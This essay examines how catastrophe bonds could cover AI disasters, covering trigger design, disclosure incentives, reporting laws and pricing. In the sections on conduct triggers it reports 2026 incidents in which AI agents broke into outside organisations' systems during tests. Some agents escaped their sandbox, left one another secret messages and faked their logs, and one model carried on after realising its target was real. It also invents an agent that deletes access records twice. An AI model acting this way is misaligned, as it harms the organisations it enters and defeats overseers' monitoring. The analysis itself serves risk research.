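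Clear rules can settle some of these disagreements. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 severe incidents at services that run AI models for customers into infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine and operational failures. The people who sorted them agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they were choosing between technical faults in incidents that engineers had already examined. It is much harder to agree on whether an attacker's AI system did something the attacker could not have done alone.

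### Ignoring cause, waiting for a court or appointing a panel

A bond pays fastest if its trigger doesn't depend on what caused the damage, because it can pay as soon as the damage reaches the threshold. But investors then charge for every event that could do the same damage. Such a bond is in effect a cyber, blackout or pandemic bond that also covers damage caused by AI.

A bond that pays out regardless of what caused the damage loses most of the incentive that Reti and Weil wanted from their safety index. Suppose a $100 million bond has an expected loss of 2 percent a year from all causes, and the sponsor pays three times the expected loss, or $6 million a year. If AI accounts for a tenth of the risk, a safety improvement that halves the AI risk lowers the expected loss from 2 to 1.9 percent. At the same multiple, the premium falls by $300,000 a year, which is far too little to influence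 a developer.

How much this matters depends on the sponsor and the disaster. An insurer that has promised to compensate companies for lost business owes them the same whether an AI agent or a burst water pipe caused the outage, so it would want a bond that pays in both cases. If the bond covered deaths from disease, its price would mostly reflect the risk of natural outbreaks, and a developer that wanted cover only for engineered pathogens would mostly be paying for cover it didn't want.

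Reti and Weil suggest a compromise in which a measurable event would move the investors' money into escrow, and a court would later have to confirm liability before anyone could spend it. This would keep the money available until the end of the case, even if the bond had matured and the developer had gone bankrupt. However, victims would receive nothing until the court ruled. If a case took three years and investors wanted 6 percentage points a year while they waited, a $100 million bond would cost another $18 million.

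Liability also differs from cause. A court could find that an AI system had caused a blackout but that its developer had not been negligent, in which case the investors would get their money back. Many lawsuits end in a settlement, as Robby Starbuck's case against Meta did, so there may never be a ruling. The contract would at least have to treat a settlement above a certain size as confirmation, which would give the developer some control over the payout.

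A panel of experts with a deadline could be much quicker than a court. Britain's non-profit Cyber Monitoring Centre already has a committee that rates cyber events on a scale like the one for hurricanes. It rates them by financial impact and the number of British organisations affected, according to techUK's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched*, and publishes a report to support each rating. The committee aims to rate an event within 30 days, though Computer Weekly notes that the deadline is not binding.

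In practice the rating has taken longer. Hackers struck the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in late August 2025, and the CMC published its rating in the second half of October, more than seven weeks later, though that is still short compared with a lawsuit. The CMC called the attack a Category 3 event that had cost about £1.9 billion and harmed more than 5,000 other organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. BusinessCloud reports that the modelled range was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, depending on how soon production recovered. If a bond had a threshold of £2 billion, its payout would have depended on an estimate too uncertain to show whether losses had passed that threshold.

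The CMC rates the size of an event and doesn't have to decide whether AI caused it. A panel for an AI bond would, and it would need a narrower question than "was AI responsible?" It could ask whether the damage would have reached the threshold without an AI system's actions. This test handles several cases fairly well. An AI system that tricks a human into helping counts as a cause, several systems working together count as one cause, and a human's willing help doesn't cancel the AI's part. If a person used AI to obtain a biological weapon, the panel would have to judge whether they could have obtained it anyway, and honest experts might disagree.

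The panel would also need evidence, most of which the AI developer would hold. If the developer is the sponsor and the payout covers its own liabilities, it can collect only by showing that its system caused the disaster, and claimants could use the same evidence against it in court. If the payout goes straight to victims, the developer has an incentive to blame something else. A contract could require the developer to hand over its logs within a week and let the panel assume that AI was a cause if the developer did not comply. The contract should also specify what happens if the panel misses its deadline. If a missed deadline meant no payout, anyone who wanted to prevent a payout could do so by delaying the panel.

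The parties could also split the payout, with 40 percent due on the damage alone and 60 percent if the panel finds that AI was a cause. If AI is a cause of a tenth of qualifying events, the average event would cost investors 40% + 10% × 60%, or 46 percent of their principal. With a 2 percent chance of an event each year, the expected annual loss would be 0.92 percent, compared with 2 percent if the bond ignored cause and 0.2 percent if it covered AI alone. For blackouts and epidemics this seems the best compromise, because some money arrives early and the sponsor doesn't pay the full price of covering every storm or natural virus. For outages, an insurer's loss doesn't depend on the cause, so ignoring the cause is simpler and probably better.

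### A worked outage trigger

Suppose an insurer, Harbour, sells cover for lost business to companies that depend on AI models. It sponsors a one-year, $100 million bond with the following trigger.

- **Services.** The bond covers three named AI providers. A provider counts as working if any of its listed models answers, so the loss of one new model doesn't matter.
- **Measurement.** The calculation agent is a monitoring firm that does no other business with Harbour or the providers. Every minute, it sends each provider 100 short test requests from several independent networks. A request fails if no valid answer arrives within 30 seconds.
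- **Failed hours.** Each minute counts in proportion to the share of requests that fail. If fewer than 20 percent fail, the minute counts as zero, which keeps out routine errors.
- **Period.** The agent adds up a provider's failed hours over any 72 hours in a row.
- **Cause.** The bond pays whatever the cause, except that time during which a government order keeps the provider offline doesn't count.
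- **Payment.** The agent reports within two business days of a provider reaching a threshold, and the money reaches Harbour five business days after the report.

With f(t) as the share of requests that fail in minute t, and f(t) set to zero below 0.2, the number of failed hours is

H = (1/60) × Σ f(t), added over the 72-hour period

| Failed hours in 72 hours | Total share of the bond paid | Harbour receives |
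|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | 0% | Nothing |
| 12 to under 24 | 25% | $25 million |
| 24 to under 36 | 50% | $50 million |
| 36 to under 48 | 75% | $75 million |
| 48 or more | 100% | $100 million |

Storm insurance also uses steps like these. In an example from Maarek and Sansom (2024), $20 million of cover pays 50, 75 or 100 percent if a hurricane of category 3, 4 or 5, respectively, passes within 50 miles. Harbour's first step is smaller, so less money depends on whether it is reached.

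The AWS outage of October 2025 shows roughly how high the lowest threshold is. If half the users had recovered completely after 2.5 hours and the other half had stayed cut off until the outage ended 12.3 hours later, the total would have been 2.5 + 0.5 × 12.3, or about 8.7 failed hours. A similar outage at an AI provider would not trigger the bond.

#### An invented outage

An AI agent that maintains one provider's servers deletes the records that control customers' access. Engineers restore the records from a backup, but the agent is still running and deletes them again the next day.

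| Period | Hours | Requests that fail | Failed hours | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. | 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Tuesday 7 p.m. to Wednesday 9 a.m. | 14 | 50% | 7 | 17 |
| Wednesday 9 a.m. to 11 a.m. | 2 | 0% | 0 | 17 |
| Wednesday 11 a.m. to 11 p.m. | 12 | 100% | 12 | 29 |
| Wednesday 11 p.m. to Thursday 9 a.m. | 10 | 15% | 0 | 29 |

The total reaches 12 at 11 p.m. on Tuesday and 24 at 6 p.m. on Wednesday. The agent's reports are due on Thursday and Friday. Harbour receives $25 million by the following Thursday and another $25 million a day later, ten days after the outage began. The provider announces that the real cause was an engineer who gave the AI agent too much access, but this does not affect the bond's payout. Harbour's claims eventually come to $65 million, so the $50 million payout covers about three quarters of them.

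Other definitions of an outage would have led to very different payouts. A bond that required 24 continuous hours of complete failure would have paid nothing, since the longest stretch was 12 hours. If the contract had used the same thresholds but counted from the first fault until everything was normal, the outage would have counted as 48 hours and Harbour would have received the full $100 million. Adding up the failed hours within a 72-hour window also avoids an argument about whether two hours of normal service on Wednesday morning split one outage into two.

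#### Checking it against older bonds

The 12-hour minimum excludes small outages but, unlike the pandemic bond's 12-week wait, doesn't delay payment for large ones. The pandemic bond's growth rate could fall, but the total for a 72-hour period can only rise as the period goes on, so the agent can report each threshold as soon as the provider reaches it.

Late data should be rare, because the agent collects its own data and doesn't rely on the provider. But the monitor could fail together with the service it monitors. During the AWS outage, Artemis noticed that its own catastrophe bond charts had gone offline because they ran on AWS. Harbour's contract should therefore name fallback sources in a fixed order, as Chile's earthquake bond does. The first should be a second monitoring firm on different networks, and the next should be the provider's own incident log. In October 2026, the reinsurer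 Liberty Mutual Re and a partner, Celest.Science, announced that they would explore fallback data for parametric triggers, according to *Liberty Mutual Re and Celest.Science explore parametric trigger data fallback* (Willard, 2026).

With stepped payouts, one more minute of failure at a threshold can add $25 million. A sliding scale from nothing at 12 hours to the full amount at 48 would reduce the value of a minute to about $46,000. This would make the result less tempting to dispute, but it would also produce some very small payouts. Harbour's invented 29-hour outage would then have paid (29 − 12) / 36 of the bond, or about $47 million, so payouts in the middle of the range would change little.

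For Harbour to pay, only one number has to pass a threshold and only one listed provider has to fail. Harbour could also require a second provider to fail, an industry-wide loss of $500 million, and a finding that AI was the cause. If each of these extra conditions held independently in half of all qualifying outages, the bond would pay in one of every eight. With these conditions, it would not have paid for the invented outage, which hit a single provider.

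The exclusion for government orders is also a condition, and it could leave out much of the damage. If officials shut a provider down because its AI agents were attacking other companies, Harbour's policyholders might lose weeks of business, but only the hours before the order would count under the bond. Investors would probably insist on the exclusion anyway, since they can't use records of past outages to estimate how often a government will decide to switch off an AI model.

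## Triggers that measure what an AI system did

A trigger that measures what an AI system did would address causation directly. Reti and Weil give the example of an AI system that, without human direction, gains access to resources above a set threshold. A trigger could also be based on the number of outside organisations whose computers a system entered without permission.

Such a trigger might also pay out before the damage is complete. If an AI system took control of thousands of computers, money for investigators and repairs could arrive before the system used them to hurt anyone. But Reti and Weil acknowledge that someone has to work out which measurable events reliably indicate a catastrophe. In 2026, AI systems from several developers broke into outside organisations' computers, mostly during safety tests. These incidents show how a conduct trigger might have performed.

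### Four incidents from 2026

| Incident | When it happened | Who detected it | When others learned of it | What a contract could count | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | Public 16 July; OpenAI named its own models 21 July | One company, about 700 agents, more than 17,000 actions | Intrusion into parts of its systems |
| Anthropic's Claude models | From April | Anthropic, 23 to 24 July | Victims from 27 July; public 30 July | Three organisations, six test runs | Login details, and access to several hundred rows of data |
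| Google's Gemini | May | Irregular, the testing firm, told Google in late July | Public about 18 September | Three companies | None reported |
| OpenAI's agent at a Medicare portal in Australia | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Government 10 September; public 24 September | One portal | Non-public files, but no sign of access to patient records |

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, is the only victim known to have noticed an intrusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack by itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to an internal test. The count of 700 agents comes from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached other outside systems, so a count of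 one organisation is probably too low.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that in six of those runs, Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic could at first reach only two, and neither had noticed anything.

The security firm Irregular had run those tests for Anthropic and also ran the Google test. The same problem led to breaches by models from four developers, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google confirmed its incident only after a newspaper had reported it. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the three companies.

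The agent in the Australian case was researching public spending on health when it entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, citing papers released in parliament, that OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. OpenAI emailed a public inbox on 10 September, and staff read the message the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

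A bond with a conduct trigger could not have paid out before the damage was done in any of these cases. The agents at Hugging Face carried out their 17,000 actions within hours, while even a fast parametric bond takes days to pay. In the other three cases, weeks or months passed before anyone noticed. Early payment would help more if an AI system kept control of outside computers for a long time and somebody knew about it.

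### What to count

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the money lost in any of the four incidents, and what can be counted, such as the number of organisations entered, is a poor guide to those losses. A bond that paid $10 million for each organisation entered would have paid $10 million for the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of agents took part, and $30 million for the Google test, in which the model reportedly took nothing.

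The unit a trigger counts matters as much as the threshold. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and entered one company. In another, code from the model ran on 15 outside systems, but Anthropic lists only one organisation as breached. A contract with a threshold of ten would have paid out for the first incident if it counted scanned targets, and for the second if it counted systems that ran the code, but for neither if it counted breached organisations.

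A high threshold would exclude small incidents. A bond might pay only if an AI system controlled 1,000 outside computers for 24 hours, or entered 100 organisations within a month. None of the four incidents is known to have come close to either threshold, which is reasonable for cover against catastrophes. But a single intrusion at a company that runs a power grid could do more harm than intrusions at 100 small shops. The contract could weight organisations by type, as Cumulus Re puts cloud regions into tiers, so that a grid operator counted for 50 and a shop for one. The payout would then track the loss more closely, although an intruder that only looked around a grid operator's files would still count for 50.

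A conduct trigger also leaves room for argument about cause. Nobody disputes that AI systems carried out these intrusions, but the developers describe them differently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access when a misconfiguration had left it open. Papyshev and colleagues define rogue behaviour as a departure from an AI system's stated objectives or safety policies. OpenAI's incident would probably meet that definition, but Anthropic could argue that its models did what the test asked.

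The next table applies three possible trigger wordings to the incidents. The last adapts a proposal from OpenAI. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked the state to make developers monitor their models for behaviour that might get past another organisation's defences and expose its confidential data. A trigger needs an event, so it would have to require an actual breach.

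| The bond pays if an AI system | Hugging Face | Anthropic | Google | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets around its developer's controls on internet access | Yes | No, access was open | No, access was open | Unclear |
| Enters an outside organisation's systems without permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enters them and obtains confidential information | Probably | Yes, in at least one case | Probably not | Probably |

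The second wording is the easiest to apply, because the organisation can confirm that it gave no permission and nobody has to judge what the system was trying to do. A trigger that depended on whether the system knew its target was real would be much harder to apply, because a calculation agent would have to decide this from the system's written reasoning. Anthropic reports that one of its models realised its target was real and carried on, a second considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, and a third stopped.

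### Reasons to report and reasons to keep quiet

The developer holds most of the evidence of what its AI system did. Hugging Face could tell that automated agents were attacking it, but OpenAI's records connected the attack to OpenAI. Whether a developer would share such records depends partly on who receives the payout.

If the developer receives the payout, a harmless intrusion could be very profitable. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular allowed intrusions into three real organisations, and the known costs were small. A dishonest developer with a $100 million bond could arrange a similar misunderstanding, and investors would struggle to prove that it was deliberate. Investors could limit the payout to the developer's actual costs, but that would turn the bond into an indemnity bond and bring back the slow settlement of claims.

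If the money goes to the victims, both the developer and the investors would be better off if an incident stayed hidden. The developer gains nothing from reporting it and may face lawsuits, lose customers and pay a higher safety-linked coupon on its next bond. Investors wouldn't press the developer to report, since they lose their principal if the incident comes to light.

An insurer that covers the victims would be a better sponsor. It would want to find intrusions, could ask its policyholders for their records, and has no AI system of its own to release. It would still need the developer's help to show which system was responsible.

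Developers can also delay disclosing an incident for reasons unrelated to a bond. Google said it had no need to announce its incident because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving Australian agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Both explanations may be sincere, but the delays would still have held up payment to victims.

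The four incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only incidents that became public. KQED asks how often models have broken out at companies that chose not to mention it, and nobody outside those companies knows.

### What reporting laws would supply

A legal duty to report could give the calculation agent a document that the developer must file whether or not it wants the bond to pay. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the text in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four things:

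- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

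The first three require harm, so a bond that relied on them could not pay before harm occurred. Only the fourth tests conduct alone. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring that behaviour out. This exclusion is narrower than KQED's reading, which would cover the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company, and Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Somebody could therefore argue that the fourth test covered the incident. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

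| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred | Without undue delay |
| The report goes to | The Office of Emergency Services or, in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | A new state office | The European Commission's AI Office |

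New York's law will be quicker, but it was not yet in force in late 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the law shares some key definitions with California's. New York's law would therefore probably have missed the same incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it also defines by their results, such as a death, serious harm to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's voluntary code of practice comes closer to a conduct test because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, though a contract would still need its own definition of "serious".

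Even a report filed on time would give the calculation agent little of the information it needs. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes the number of organisations entered or the size of the loss. IRMI also notes that only New York's attorney general can enforce that state's law, so neither victims nor investors could sue a developer for failing to report.

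California also keeps the reports confidential, exempting them from its public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymized yearly summary, which might help modellers estimate how often serious incidents occur but could not trigger a particular bond. The parties could require the developer to send the calculation agent a copy of every report it files. But that would give the developer a new reason to decide that an incident fell short of the legal definition. Legislators were already unsure in the law's first year whether companies were complying.

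Victims could provide a check by filing their own reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state's page for such reports, also accepts them from members of the public, so a company like Hugging Face could file one. But most of the victims in 2026 apparently didn't know they were victims, so they couldn't have reported anything.

### Outside evaluators

An evaluator with access to the developer's records could look for incidents instead of waiting for a report. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest had happened about three months before, and the information had been in Anthropic's files all along.

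Evaluators have so far worked on terms set by the developer. On 26 August, about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis of it. Mission Local says OpenAI limited the analysis to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, from 7 to 13 July.

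The evaluators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. This limit would hardly matter for a simple conduct trigger, because the calculation agent needs to know only what the AI agents did and when. But a penalty for late disclosure depends on when the developer found out, so the limit would matter a great deal there.

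A bond could settle the evaluator's access in advance. The contract would name the evaluator as calculation agent, give it the right to inspect records throughout the term, and require an answer within, for example, ten business days of a suspected incident. The evaluator's fee would be one of the bond's expenses, so the developer could not withhold it after an unwelcome finding.

An evaluator may itself be partly responsible for an incident, as Irregular was for tests that left internet access open, so the calculation agent should not be a firm that runs tests for the same developer. An AI system may also be able to alter the record of its own conduct, as OpenAI's agents did. Hurricane bonds don't have this problem, because a hurricane can destroy a wind gauge but can't falsify its readings. The contract would have to require logs that the AI system cannot change, and a comparison of those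 logs with records from the organisations the system entered.

Public incident registers can't replace that access. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the entry on Anthropic's breaches in the OECD's incident monitor, is dated 1 September, a month after Anthropic's announcement. An AI system wrote the summary, and the page carries a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view. The monitor can help researchers classify incidents that are already public, but not discover new ones.

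### Making late disclosure expensive

Contract terms could also give the developer a reason to come forward. Let C be what a developer loses by reporting an incident, q the chance that it comes out anyway, and F the penalty for having hidden it. If the developer keeps quiet, its average loss is q × (C + F). Reporting is cheaper if C is less than that, which means

F > C × (1 − q) / q

| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Penalty needed if reporting costs $20 million |
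|---|---|
| 50% | More than $20 million |
| 25% | More than $60 million |
| 10% | More than $180 million |

Outsiders exposed two of the four incidents of 2026. Hugging Face announced the attack on itself, and a newspaper revealed the Google test. The true chance that outsiders will expose an incident is probably well below half, because the count omits incidents that stayed hidden. Reti and Weil imagine each developer paying about $10 million a year in premiums, so a penalty of a full year's premium would be too small in every row of the table. To make the penalty large enough, the developer would have to put up a large deposit at the start, or a legislature would have to set the penalty by law.

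If an evaluator's inspections raised the chance of discovery from 10 to 50 percent, the necessary penalty would fall from $180 million to $20 million. Rewarding employees or victims who report an incident would have a similar effect. California already has a channel through which AI developers' employees can report dangers.

A daily charge would fit better for a developer that is slow rather than secretive, but the contract has to say when the charge begins. If a developer owed $100,000 for each day from the intrusion until it told the victim, OpenAI would owe $8.4 million for the 84 days in the Medicare case. Anthropic would owe about $9 million to $12 million for its earliest incident, even though it looked for the intrusions voluntarily and began telling victims three days after finding them all.

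If the charge instead started at discovery, Anthropic would owe $300,000 and OpenAI about $2.9 million. That seems fairer, but a developer that never searched its records would owe nothing. California's 15-day limit has the same weakness. A charge that starts at discovery therefore works only if developers must also search their records, for example through a monthly review of all test runs, which the evaluator can repeat on a sample.

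The penalty could go into the fund that compensates victims. It should not come out of the payout, because that would punish victims for the developer's failure to report the incident. It should not go to investors either, because they already gain when an incident stays hidden.

The bond would also have to stay open after its term ends, or a developer could avoid a payout by not disclosing an incident until the investors had been repaid. Six months would have been long enough for all four incidents to become public. If investors wanted 6 percentage points a year during the extension, those six months would add $3 million to the cost of a $100 million bond.

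## What investors could price and how much loss they could carry

A well-written trigger is useless unless investors can price it. Reti and Weil roughly estimate the price and how much cover developers could buy. They assume that five leading developers each pay $10 million a year and that investors expect to lose 2 percent of their principal a year. They also assume that investors would want to be paid 4 to 6 times their expected loss, because the risk is new and hard to model. On these assumptions, the developers' payments would buy $350 million to $500 million of cover.

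### Checking the estimate

Reti and Weil calculate the yearly payment as a share of the cover:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

The usual multiple, which Artemis also uses, already includes the whole coupon above the risk-free rate, so the annual payment is 8 to 12 percent of the cover, and $50 million a year buys $417 million to $625 million of cover. Adding the 2 percent again would raise the payment to 10 to 14 percent and reduce the cover to between $357 million and $500 million.

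The 2 percent figure, which nobody has measured, matters much more than this correction. The table holds the premium at $50 million and the multiple at 4 to 6, and varies only the expected loss.

| Expected loss per year | Payment, usual definition | Cover, usual definition | Cover, Reti and Weil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% to 3% | $1.67 billion to $2.5 billion | $1.43 billion to $2 billion |
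| 2% | 8% to 12% | $417 million to $625 million | $357 million to $500 million |
| 5% | 20% to 30% | $167 million to $250 million | $143 million to $200 million |

On the usual definition, the largest figure for cover is 15 times the smallest. The range would probably be narrower in practice, because investors accept lower multiples on riskier bonds. In the second quarter of 2026, Artemis recorded multiples above 10 on some notes with an expected loss below 1 percent, and an average multiple of 1.97 on notes that paid more than 11 percentage points. A multiple of 10 on an expected loss of 0.5 percent would give $1 billion of cover, and a multiple of 2 on an expected loss of 5 percent would give $500 million.

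Investors probably wouldn't accept a multiple of 2 for AI risk. The whole market averaged 2.29 that quarter, down from 3.14 a year earlier, but most of it covered American storms, which modellers have studied for decades. Multiples on earlier bonds for unfamiliar risks varied too widely to settle the question. The pandemic bond sold at multiples below 2, and Credit Suisse's operational risk bond sold at 20 to 40.

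If each of the five developers sponsored its own bond, a disaster caused by one of them would pay out only that developer's fifth of the total cover, or about $70 million to $100 million on Reti and Weil's figures. A shared bond could pay out the full amount at once, but the other four developers would then have no cover.

Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required cover and investors gained confidence. The developers would then together have to pay 10 to 14 percent of that amount each year, or $300 million to $700 million.

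### Estimating a loss that has never happened

The US Treasury has a similar problem with terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government shares insurers' losses from the largest attacks. Past attacks are too few to show what the next one might cost, so each year the Treasury invents an attack, describes it in detail, and asks insurers what they would owe under their existing policies.

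The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) includes insurers' estimates of their claims from a hypothetical attack, and of how those claims would be split between themselves, their reinsurers and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a cargo plane full of fuel over data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The cloud service is back within a week. The estimated claims total about $14.6 billion, almost nine tenths of it from the cyberattack. The true figure would be higher, because small insurers did not have to respond and the estimates left out liability claims. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, came to only $1.5 billion.

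Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the government run a similar exercise for AI. They argue that insurers already have much of the necessary knowledge, since a cyberattack or a biological weapon would do the same kinds of damage whether or not AI was involved. The terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year and can compel insurers to take part. By one estimate, more than 700 did in 2017, compared with 57 firms in the scenario exercises that the Lloyd's of London insurance market ran in 2023.

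They concede that an AI disaster could be global and could set off further disasters, which a scenario about one data-centre complex would not capture. They also expect underwriting discipline to reduce the weight given to the least plausible catastrophes. The terrorism exercise gives little support for that expectation, because the Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack has happened, so their answers estimate its cost but not its likelihood.

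A bond's expected loss depends on both. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, describe a process that would estimate both. One group writes detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters gives each scenario a probability and a cost. The two groups then repeat the exercise, so that more and more disasters move from the unimagined to the imagined. The paper uses a standard insurance model of total losses up to time t:

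X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of disasters by time t, and each Z is the cost of one disaster. The underwriters have to estimate how often disasters happen and how much they cost, without a record of either.

An invented example shows how such estimates would set a bond's price. The bond pays out in full if a single AI disaster costs insurers more than $10 billion, and the underwriters have three scenarios.

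| Scenario | Chance per year | Cost to insurers | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major AI provider fails for three days | 2% | $3 billion | Nothing |
| A worm written by AI spreads through office computers | 0.5% | $15 billion | In full |
| AI helps attackers disable several power grids | 0.1% | $60 billion | In full |

The expected loss is 0.5% + 0.1%, or 0.6 percent a year. Suppose a second team agrees on every probability but thinks the three-day failure would cost $12 billion. That failure would then also trigger the bond, and the expected loss would rise to 2.6 percent. At a multiple of 5, $50 million a year would buy $385 million of cover instead of $1.67 billion.

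The list of scenarios omits any disaster that nobody thought of, so it probably understates the risk unless the underwriters exaggerate the scenarios it includes. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that repetition cannot remove this ambiguity.

Computer models can supply the missing probabilities, at least for cyberattacks. The Federal Insurance Office ran 10,000 simulations of a ransomware worm against the cyber policies of 61 insurers. In the model, losses reach $3.29 billion in a 1-in-100 year and $49.21 billion in a 1-in-1,000 year. A bond that started paying at $3.29 billion would therefore have an attachment probability of 1 percent.

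These figures rest on far less evidence than those for hurricanes, though they look as precise. The office compares the scenario to the WannaCry worm of 2017, which cost insurers about $60 million, less than a fiftieth of the model's 1-in-100 loss. Companies have bought much more cyber insurance since then, so the model may be right, but the loss record can't confirm it. Zhu (2026) points out in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that insurers developed cyber insurance using scenarios and catastrophe models before they had much claims data. That precedent suggests that investors will buy a bond based on such estimates, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are accurate.

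### The bond market against the possible losses

Investors held $65.6 billion of catastrophe bonds and related securities at the end of June 2026, according to Artemis. A $500 million AI bond would be less than 1 percent of that. Demand was strong in the second quarter, when notes grew during marketing by an average of 32 percent from their initial target size. Their coupons averaged 6.63 percentage points above the risk-free rate, so an AI bond paying 8 to 12 points above it would have stood out.

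Investors had bought few catastrophe bonds on risks resembling AI disasters. In the first half of 2026, they bought almost $18 billion of catastrophe bonds, of which $385 million covered risks such as cyberattacks and terrorism. The first AI bonds would have to raise at least as much as that whole category did, and the $3 billion to $5 billion that Reti and Weil foresee would be 5 to 8 percent of all catastrophe bonds outstanding.

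The possible losses are far larger. The table uses the Treasury's two scenarios and its simulated worm. It also uses an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage, which Trout and colleagues discuss, and an attack on nuclear power plants, which Carpenter and colleagues cite from the terrorism program.

| Scenario | Loss | Share that $500 million would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in Newark | $1.5 billion, insured | 33% |
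| Attack on data centres and a cloud provider | $14.6 billion, insured | 3.4% |
| Ransomware worm, 1-in-1,000 year | $49.2 billion, insured | 1.0% |
| AI catastrophe | About $100 billion, direct damage | 0.5% |
| Attack on nuclear plants with a large release of radioactive material | More than $240 billion | 0.2% |

Even the whole catastrophe bond market would not cover the $100 billion. Trout and colleagues add that such a catastrophe could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown, and that direct health-related losses from COVID-19 exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone. A $500 million bond could protect one insurer or pay for the first weeks of an emergency response, but it could not compensate the public for a national disaster.

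A government can pay much more because it doesn't have to set the money aside first. In the Ashburn scenario, the Treasury would pay about $4.8 billion and recover it afterwards through surcharges on commercial insurance policies. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, wants a separate federal reinsurance program for cyber risk. In its comment to the Treasury, FDD (2026) argues that private markets cannot diversify the risk away because one flaw found by AI could hit thousands of organisations at once.

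Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, likewise see dependence on a few AI models as the newest problem for insurers. But they attribute the absence of AI catastrophe bonds to the lack of an accepted parametric trigger, not to a lack of money. A provider's outage or its withdrawal of a faulty model, they argue, may not match what insurers lose. They think policyholder-owned insurers will probably appear before such bonds do.

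### Losing money along with the stock market

Hurricane bonds attract investors partly because storms don't move share prices, but an AI disaster probably would. According to Trout and colleagues, the leading AI-related companies have produced about three quarters of the return on the S&P 500 index of large American companies since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. A pension fund that holds ordinary index funds therefore already has a large stake in AI. If it also bought AI catastrophe bonds, it could lose money on both at the same time.

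Such an investor should charge more the further her other savings would fall. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's wealth. If a disaster cuts her wealth by a fifth, each dollar lost on the bond hurts 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, times as much. She then needs a coupon about 2.5 percentage points above the risk-free rate, instead of 2, to make up for an expected loss of 2 percent. If her wealth halves, she needs 4 points.

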